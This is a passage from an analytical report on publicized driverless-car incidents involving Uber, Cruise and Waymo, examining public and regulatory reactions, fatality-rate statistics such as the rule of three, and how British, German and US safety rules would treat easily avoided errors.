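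The law firm couldn't determine which video the DMV had seen, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. Smith also notes that Cruise at first left out the dragging but mentioned it in a later report to NHTSA.

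#### Which of the three cost Cruise its permits?

The DMV relied on both the dragging and the disclosure. The legal grounds listed by CBS News include creating an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresenting safety information. It is unclear from this list whether either would have been enough alone.

The DMV's responses to other driving failures are a partial guide to how much an accusation of dishonesty matters. After an earlier incident involving a Cruise robotaxi and a fire truck with its siren and lights on, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. In 2026, when Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, the DMV barred them from freeways but let them continue on other streets. It suspended a whole driverless service only after the dragging, the one case that also involved an accusation of dishonesty. The comparison isn't decisive, because the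 dragging was also the most serious of these failures.

General public hostility to driverless cars, another possible explanation, can't account for why only Cruise lost its permits, because Waymo ran robotaxis in the same city under the same regulators and kept its permits. KQED did report growing opposition to driverless cars and several other Cruise crashes before the suspension. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) also says that the city had already asked the CPUC for safety requirements before any expansion.

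Cruise recalled its software, replaced its senior managers and laid off much of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking this rule, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

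NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo updated its software by mid-November and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars in December, but the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete.

One of these errors is less simple than it looks, even though every driving student learns to stop for a school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. Three cars then passed the bus on the other side of the road. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the bus's stop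 arms were still out. Another car followed it.

Six vehicles therefore passed the bus, and five of them presumably had human drivers. The Waymo had correctly stopped, but a human gave it false information. An attentive driver would have avoided the violation, but the other five drivers didn't. The federal investigation covers only the Waymo, partly because investigators can ask the company to change thousands of cars at once, whereas the other five drivers are unconnected to one another.

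Nobody was hurt in that incident, but it led the NTSB to open an investigation alongside NHTSA's. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further violation on March 25. Waymo kept operating in Austin throughout.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as drivers are supposed to. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it's safe to go, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and others had to swerve around them.

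Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county transportation authority (SFCTA) describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but fewer cars may have stalled because one car can stall several times.

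There were no reports of crashes or injuries from the stoppages, but SFCTA says that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. If the ambulance delay had harmed a patient, no crash table would have included the injury.

Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening and restarted it on Sunday afternoon, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In March 2026, city supervisors held a hearing that filled the chamber and an overflow room. Union workers and ride-hailing drivers rallied outside, worried about jobs and safety. Waymo apologized and said it could now alert its whole fleet to an outage, so cars would not have to request help at each dark traffic light. It declined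 to say how many remote workers it had per car.

No agency took away a permit over the outage. The following August, CPUC (2026) approved a request Waymo had filed under the state's rules for paid driverless rides. California also adopted tougher rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can now order driverless cars to stay out of an area, and the DMV can restrict the permits of companies whose cars go in anyway. Those powers partly implement an earlier law, so the outage can't be the only reason for them.

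### A child struck in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from video. The girl got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

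Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the modeled human's collision would have had at least (14/6)² ≈ 5.4 times as much energy. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed, so the figure of under 6 mph still comes only from Waymo.

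Even if the model is accurate, it can't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly, because it starts with the human driver in the same place and at the same speed as the Waymo. NHTSA (2026) is investigating the broader question of whether the car was appropriately cautious with a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car had also left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet before the point of impact, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

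It therefore remains unclear whether an attentive driver would have avoided this crash. Locally, critics wanted Waymo suspended, while some street-safety advocates defended it, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. Media outlets worldwide covered the collision, as Santa Monica Lookout's *Details of Waymo Collision with Child Released* (2026) noted. Two federal agencies opened investigations, but California did not change Waymo's permits.

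### Freeway construction zones

On May 18, 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. Waymo stopped offering freeway trips in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, issued its June recall, and restarted the trips in late July after updating its software. In November, three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). In a separate incident that month, another Waymo seemed to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread on social media, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

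On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they kept entering areas where people were working. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway trips in its other markets. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* summarizes two more recalls that Waymo filed soon afterwards, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person is directing traffic.

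This restriction is the harshest official response to any Waymo incident described here, although nobody had been hurt. The DMV emphasized that the problem had come back after earlier restrictions and corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would have been a weak defense, because its benchmark comparison leaves out freeways. The lack of injuries in the three November incursions is also weak evidence of safety, since all three would end harmlessly one time in eight even if each had a 50% chance of hurting someone. The DMV may have been reacting to the injuries it expected rather than to how foolish the errors looked.

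### Injuries that drew little reaction

On November 16, 2026, five days after the freeway ban took effect, an oncoming vehicle hit a Waymo that was stopped at an intersection in Phoenix. The impact pushed the Waymo into a second one and the vehicle behind. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. The most seriously injured person was reportedly the driver who hit the Waymo. Police said speed may have contributed. Neither Waymo appears to have been at fault, and the crash led to no known restrictions on the company.

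Two recent crashes in Atlanta are even less well known. In the first, a pickup truck going the wrong way down a one-way street turned, and its trailer scraped a Waymo that had stopped to let the truck pass. The Waymo's passenger went to hospital with what the company called alleged minor injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In the second, also listed by The Machine Record, a car drove into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light at 3:46 a.m., and a passenger reported a moderate injury. Both passengers reported injuries at least as serious as the girl's in Santa Monica.

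### What happened to public opinion

The clearest before-and-after survey figures are for the Tempe crash. In AAA surveys, 63% of US drivers said in late 2017 that they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share was 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death, and 71% in January 2019, a drop small enough to be sampling error.

That rise is hard to attribute to Uber's crash. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, died in California five days after Herzberg, so the April survey measured the effect of both deaths. AAA's measure of fear also changes a lot without a widely publicized death. It was 78% in early 2017, higher than after the two deaths.

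By early 2025, about six in ten drivers were afraid of driverless cars, close to the level before the Tempe crash. But AAA had by then added "unsure" as an answer, which probably lowered the share who said they were afraid, so this isn't firm evidence that trust had recovered.

The later incidents had no obvious effect on national opinion. JD Power's confidence index was the same in April 2026 as in 2024, although the later reading came after most of the early school bus violations, the power cut and the Santa Monica crash. An index published about once a year would not show a fall that lasted a few weeks, so people may have briefly lost trust or hardly reacted.

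Local polls show little sign of lasting damage either. After the power cut, more than twice as many San Francisco voters viewed self-driving cars positively as negatively. In the Texas poll from June 2026, Austin had the highest share of people who considered driverless cars safe, despite the school bus violations there. Neither city has a matching poll from before its incidents, so opinion could have dropped from a higher level.

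These results allow a rough comparison between Tempe and the later cases. Tempe involved a death, an error that an attentive driver might have prevented, and a technology that almost nobody had used. The errors in the later cases were at least as easy to avoid, but most caused little or no injury. If easily avoided errors alone greatly reduced trust, a year of school bus violations and stalled cars should have lowered JD Power's index. A more cautious reading is that improvements in the cars, or more people riding in them, offset some of the damage.

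### What happened to use

Waymo kept growing through its most publicized failures. In November 2025, CBS News reported that it offered driverless rides in five US cities. A year later it operated in 15, according to Paoletto, although the two counts may use different definitions. Its rides in California reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, after the power cut, the Santa Monica crash and the May construction-zone incidents. In November 2026 it provided more than half a million trips a week across all its cities. In October, Claims Journal ran a headline about reported plans to expand the fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars.

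Growth on this scale rules out a collapse in demand, but some people may still have stopped riding. Waymo was adding cars and cities, and a company whose rides are limited by the number of cars can lose some customers without giving fewer rides. For example, if 100,000 people in a city want a ride each week and the fleet can carry only 60,000, it would still carry 60,000 if 20,000 of those people gave up after an incident.

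A better measure would be how often existing customers opened the app in San Francisco in the weeks before and after December 20, compared with customers in Phoenix over the same weeks. Only Waymo has that data. The freeway ban will be harder to study, because trips that used the freeway now take longer. If ridership falls in Los Angeles, some people may have lost trust and others may not want longer rides.

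### Did easy errors draw more reaction than injuries?

The table compares the main incidents. The column on avoidability gives a judgment based on the investigators' accounts where they exist.

| Incident | Harm | Would an attentive driver have avoided it? | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | One death | Probably | Arizona suspended Uber's tests |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Pedestrian hospitalized | First impact unclear; dragging yes | California suspended all driverless permits |
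| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | No reported injuries | Yes | Recall, two federal investigations |
| Waymo, power cut, 2025 | No reported injuries; emergency crews delayed | Yes | City hearing |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Minor injuries | Unclear | Two federal investigations |
| Waymo, freeways, 2026 | None reported | Yes | Freeway ban, recalls |
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2026 | Three people in hospital | The Waymo was stationary | Police investigation of the crash |

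Waymo's easy errors that hurt no one drew more official reaction than the Phoenix crash, which hurt three people. They led to recalls, a packed hearing and the loss of access to California's freeways, but the weighted sum used earlier does not count the errors.

The Santa Monica crash doesn't fit this pattern. It made news around the world even though the injuries were minor and the car may have done better than a person could have. The most likely reasons are the girl's age and the school nearby. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan predicted in 2017 that the first crash to kill a child would cause a strong reaction, and this one caused a strong reaction even though nobody died. It probably also mattered that the car hit the girl, whereas in Phoenix a human driver ran into the Waymo.

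Regulators also have reasons to act on easy errors even if they don't find them more offensive. Waymo can fix software that ignores a lane closure, but a recall wouldn't stop a speeding driver from hitting a parked car. Regulators also take repeated errors seriously. The freeway ban and the second school bus inquiry each came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. If the first fixes had worked, the errors might have led only to a recall.

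Federal regulators have also tolerated odd driving. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports that Waymo's cars had behaved unexpectedly or might have broken traffic laws. Seventeen of the reports involved collisions. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that the agency closed the case after 14 months without further action, citing two recalls Waymo had already made. The recalls satisfied the regulator, and few people remember the errors.

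### The selection problem

Any list of famous incidents is biased, because incidents become famous when people react to them. Such a list leaves out harmless errors that nobody filmed and most of Waymo's 183 injury crashes.

Studying only famous incidents can mislead. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 easy errors that hurt nobody and has 200 injury crashes that its cars did nothing to cause, and 1% of each group becomes famous. Both kinds of incident are equally likely to become famous, but someone who studies only the famous ones will find 10 easy errors and 2 injury crashes, and may conclude that easy errors provoke five times as much reaction. The famous cases in this section can't show how often Waymo's cars drove through construction zones or froze at an intersection without anyone outside the company noticing.

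Cameras make this problem worse. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, bystanders filmed the cars stuck at traffic lights that were out, and a driver filmed the car that tried to get past the highway patrol. A car that misreads a sign on an empty street at night may have failed at something just as easy, but the public has no video of it.

To avoid this bias, researchers would have to choose incidents before knowing how people reacted. They could take a random sample of injury crashes from NHTSA's reports, rate how easily an attentive driver would have avoided each one, and then count the news stories, complaints and official actions that followed. NHTSA's crash reports mostly leave out errors that didn't lead to a crash, but researchers could use footage from Austin's bus cameras to study some of those. The cameras record human drivers too, so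 researchers could also compare how the public and officials respond when a person and a robotaxi pass the same bus.

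## Should safety rules weigh the kind of crash as well as the number?

Regulators have restricted driverless cars over errors that hurt no one and taken little action over crashes that hurt several people. Evidence about public trust can't settle whether they were right, because people may react most strongly to failures that do little harm.

### The case for counting only harm

A broken leg is equally bad whether the car that caused it failed to notice a stopped truck or failed to dodge a falling tree. A rule that gives extra weight to easy errors will therefore sometimes favor a fleet that causes more injuries. Suppose a regulator treats an easy error as 11 times as bad as an ordinary crash with the same injuries. One fleet has 10 ordinary injury crashes and 2 easy errors, and another has 30 ordinary injury crashes over the same distance. The first scores 10 + 2 × 11 = 32 and the second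 scores 30, so the regulator would choose the second fleet, even though it had 18 more injury crashes.

Slotkin argues that people demand flawless machines while accepting deaths caused by human drivers, and that this double standard leads to more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. Slotkin writes that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, such as the day of San Francisco's power cut, without making the news. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths for 2025, or about 100 a day, which hardly weakens the point. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* takes a similar view and treats human drivers as the control group for judging the machines.

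Counting harm is different from counting crashes. After New York City began redesigning intersections in 2014, total crashes and injuries rose in the first years while deaths fell, according to Slotkin. Someone who cares only about harm can approve of that trade, because deaths are worse than minor injuries, but they reject giving any further weight to how foolish the mistake behind a crash looked.

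### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the research organization RAND, gives the best-known estimate of how many deaths delaying driverless cars would cause. It models US road deaths under 500 scenarios, which differ in how safe the cars are at first, how quickly they improve and how quickly people adopt them, among other things. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these scenarios.

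| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late scenario begins. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them. In the rest, it would presumably have caused some additional deaths early on but saved more lives later.

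The model assumes that cars improve by driving. If developers could make them nearly perfect using simulation and small test fleets, a strict standard would cause a shorter delay and fewer deaths. Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a robotics company in the driverless-car industry, although RAND states that this did not influence the report.

The scenarios are also out of date. Driverless cars arrived as robotaxis instead of as cars for sale, and Waymo's have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, far better than the 10% at which Kalra and Groves imagined introducing them. Regulators today mostly have to decide what to do when a fleet with a good record keeps making the same mistake, and they have options besides tolerating it or waiting 20 years. California's freeway restriction, for example, let Waymo's cars keep driving on other streets.

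Even a limited restriction can cause extra injury crashes. At the rates given earlier, a restriction that moved a million miles of driving from Waymo to human drivers would cause about 3.77 − 0.67 = 3.1 more. But nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no passenger. If human drivers could carry the same passengers in half the miles, they would have about 1.9 injury crashes, so the restriction would cause only 1.2 more. Uber and Lyft drivers also travel between fares without passengers, so for trips that move to them, the increase is probably between 1.2 and 3.1.

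Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects to advocates presenting the choice as a trolley problem, as if the public had to accept some deaths to prevent more. Cities do have other options. Slotkin notes that Helsinki went a year without a road death after lowering its speed limits over decades. But a city can both lower its speed limits and allow robotaxis, so having other options isn't a reason to keep out a safer car.

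Kalra raised a more serious difficulty for the argument. She said a backlash against one crash by a fairly safe car could halt the whole industry and might ultimately cause the greatest loss of life. She concluded that the right time to introduce the cars was probably between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". On this view, even a regulator who counts only harm should be stricter about the errors most likely to cause a backlash. That reasoning is weaker now than it was in 2017, because Waymo's most publicized errors have had no obvious lasting effect on national opinion and its service has kept growing.

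### Easy errors as evidence of future harm

An easy error may matter because it predicts injuries. Suppose a fleet's software mishandles some situation once in a million miles, and one in 100 of these errors kills someone. That fault alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the death rate for all US driving. After 10 million miles, the fleet would have made about 10 such errors, but there would be a 90% chance that nobody had died. Looking into harmless errors would therefore probably give a regulator reason to act before anyone was killed.

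#### How many miles without a death are enough?

A record of no deaths is weaker evidence than it sounds. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* = 3.0 and *r* = 3/*N*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 3/0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death before the upper bound fell to the human rate. The human rate has since dropped, which raises the requirement. It was 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), which requires 273 million miles. It was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In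 History*, which requires 294 million.

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles would fall just short of either figure even if there had been no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving its cars. Besides the chain reaction in San Francisco, Slotkin describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo and was then killed by a hit-and-run driver. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

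The Dallas crash came after the period covered by Waymo's mileage figures. If both earlier deaths fall within that period, Waymo's cars were involved in 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles. With two deaths instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper bound is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate. To bring that bound down to 1.10, Waymo would need about 573 million miles in total with no further deaths.

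Leaving out deaths that other drivers caused would reduce Waymo's count to zero and its upper bound to 1.11. But the national rate includes everyone killed on the road, whoever was at fault, so the comparison would favor Waymo. The national rate is also a flawed benchmark because it counts deaths, while Waymo's record counts fatal crashes involving its cars, and several vehicles can be in the same fatal crash. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a rate of one vehicle in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles driven in 2009, or about 1.5 per 100 million. Waymo would need about 410 million miles against that benchmark. Goodall reports a requirement of 300 million miles with no fatal crash, using the same benchmark but 99% confidence.

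Waymo's cars probably reduce deaths as well as serious injuries, but the data on deaths don't yet show this. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a more general conclusion, that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other ways to demonstrate safety.

#### Miles that never tested the fault

The rule of three also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones. Waymo's benchmark comparison leaves out freeways, so its 271.3 million miles are little evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway lane. Hancock argued in 2018 that a fair comparison should count a driver's chances to crash as well as the crashes. Nobody has such a count for all driving, but a company could produce one for a single situation. If its cars had passed 30 lane closures without hurting anyone, the upper bound on the risk would be roughly 3/30, or 10% per closure. That is far too high to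 be reassuring, however many miles the cars had driven elsewhere.

An easily avoided error in such a situation is therefore informative, but regulators would do better to estimate how often each failure will recur and how much harm it could do than to focus on how easy it was to avoid. A robotaxi that sits at a green light has made an easily avoided error with little risk, while a slight misjudgment at a difficult merge may be much more dangerous. Someone who counts only harm could accept this argument, as long as they count expected harm as well as past injuries.

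### Failures across a whole fleet

Two fleets can have the same average failure rate and pose very different risks. Suppose each has 1,000 cars. In the first, each car has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping in the road on any day. On average, one car stops each day, and more than five stop on the same day only about once every four or five years. In the second, a shared fault stops all 1,000 cars at the same time once every 1,000 days. That also averages one stopped car per day, but the shared fault could block ambulances across a city.

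More driving is also less useful for ruling out such a fault. If the fault appears only in a rare citywide event, such as a large power cut, a company learns about it more from years of operation than from miles driven. Five years without a fleet-wide failure would give an upper bound of 3/5 = 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months, even if the company had doubled its fleet each year.

On the other hand, a company can repair a shared fault on every car and limit the danger before it has a fix. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway trips outside California within days of the state's order. Regulators could not take every human driver who misreads lane closures off the freeway that quickly.

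The risk of simultaneous failure is a good reason for rules that slow the release of new software, require enough remote staff for an emergency or limit how many cars depend on one system. It is a weaker reason to penalize easy errors, because a thousand cars that stop because of a subtle technical fault would block as many ambulances as a thousand that stop because they can't handle a dark traffic light.

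### Risk moved onto one group

Total injuries can fall while some people face a higher risk. Suppose human drivers injure 90 vehicle occupants and 10 cyclists over some distance, and driverless cars injure 5 occupants and 15 cyclists over the same distance. Total injuries fall by 80%, but cyclists are 50% more likely to be hurt. Many of them may never ride in a robotaxi, so they would bear the extra risk without the benefit. Unlike the arguments about predicting harm, this is a direct objection to counting only the total.

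To test for this, researchers have to compare each group's risk rather than its share of injuries, because a group's share can rise even when everyone gets safer. Deaths are too rare for such a test. The table applies the rule of three to 2025 death figures from TRIP, a transportation research group. It shows how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone in a group before the upper bound on its death rate for that group fell to the national rate.

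| Group | US deaths, 2025 | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Miles needed with no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36,640 | 1.10 | 273 million |
| Pedestrians | 6,529 | 0.20 | 1.5 billion |
| Motorcyclists | 5,758 | 0.17 | 1.7 billion |
| Cyclists | 1,148 | 0.03 | 8.7 billion |

Waymo has recently added about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would take more than 40 years to drive 8.7 billion.

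Injuries are common enough to use instead. Researchers would choose the groups before seeing any results, then estimate how many people in each group human drivers would have injured on the same streets. They would also calculate an upper bound on the number for driverless cars. Waymo had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would be expected to have 65. The 95% upper bound for a count of 9 is 15.7, which is still 76% below the human benchmark. If that benchmark is roughly right, Waymo's lower total does not come with a higher risk of injury for cyclists.

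The same can't be said of children, because Waymo's published crash types don't separate them from adults. A study of children would need enough data and a benchmark for the places and times where they are most exposed, such as streets near schools during drop-off. By the rule of three, even a record of no injuries in a group can show that the group's risk hasn't risen only if human drivers would have been expected to injure at least three people in it. Researchers who tested 20 groups separately would also have to adjust for the number of tests, or they should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% level.

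Even if a study found that driverless cars raised the risk for one group, banning them could cause more deaths than it prevented. If every group had a veto, opponents could nearly always find a small group that was worse off. Most people drive, walk and ride at different times, so someone whose risk rises in one of these roles can still benefit from a large fall in total risk.

Airbags show that regulators can sometimes address a particular kind of death without giving up a safety device's benefits. Early airbags inflated with enough force to kill people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults sitting close to the dashboard. Slotkin writes that regulators kept airbags in cars but responded to these deaths by letting manufacturers reduce the force, and that most new cars had gentler designs by 1998.

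### How the rules treat an easy error

A useful test case for safety rules is a fleet that has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but sometimes drives past traffic cones into a closed lane, so far without hurting anyone.

#### Britain

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without the cars. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. It is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers.

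The Law Commissions, which advise on changing the law, proposed three possible standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. The third was a simpler test that would have counted only the total number of crashes. Respondents to the consultation agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about almost everything else.

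The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, on which the government consulted until September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Most describe how the cars should behave, such as by obeying traffic law and responding to hazards. Under the sixth, they should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so it may permit a small increase in risk for cyclists in exchange for a large reduction for everyone else.

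The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will at first be too small to give statistically reliable results, which is the problem the rule of three describes, and collision figures become available only after the government has decided whether to authorize a car. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will improve safety overall, and plans to check this through annual monitoring.

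The cones fleet would do badly under these principles, because a careful driver doesn't enter a closed lane. Fewer crashes overall would not excuse it, since the draft says any comparison with humans should be with unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers. But the principles are considerations the transport secretary must weigh, so one error would not automatically disqualify a car. The department also says it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions. Goodall gives the example of a car queuing at a traffic light, which has nowhere to go when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

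The British standard may also spread to other countries. A United Nations regulation uses almost the same wording and is expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

#### Germany

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which reported to the transport ministry in 2017, gave more weight to the total than to the kind of crash. It advised the state to license automated driving only if the technology promised less harm than human driving, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". If that condition was met, the commission said, technically unavoidable risks were no reason to keep the cars off the road.

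The cones fleet could therefore get a license. The commission would probably still have wanted the fault fixed, since a risk that better software can remove is avoidable. It also placed the protection of individuals above utilitarian calculation, and its rules for unavoidable crashes said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

#### The United States

US federal regulators generally let a driving system go on the road without approving it first. NHTSA then looks for defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and a defect can meet that test before anyone gets hurt. The cones fleet would probably face a recall, as Waymo did in June. Its low injury rate might affect how urgently the agency acted, but the fleet would still have a defect.

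California requires permits, so its DMV can also restrict where a fleet drives. The DMV based its November freeway restriction on the danger to people in construction zones. That reason concerns expected harm to a particular group, and it applies whether or not a human would find the mistake easy to avoid.

| Approach | Main question | Would it fault the cones fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only past harm | Are there fewer injuries? | No |
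| British act and draft principles | Does the car drive like a careful and competent person? | Yes, though not automatically |
| German ethics commission | Is there less harm overall? | Not enough to refuse a license |
| US federal defect law | Does a fault pose an unreasonable risk? | Probably, through a recall |
| California permits | Is it safe to operate here? | Yes, where the fault is dangerous |

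Suppose a fleet has the opposite problem. Its cars obey every rule but stop so cautiously that other drivers keep running into them, and more people get hurt than before. This fleet would fail the German test. In Britain it might pass the behavioral checks, and the government might discover the problem only through its annual monitoring. In the US, NHTSA would have to show that the cautious stopping was a defect, which would be difficult if the other driver was legally at fault in every crash.
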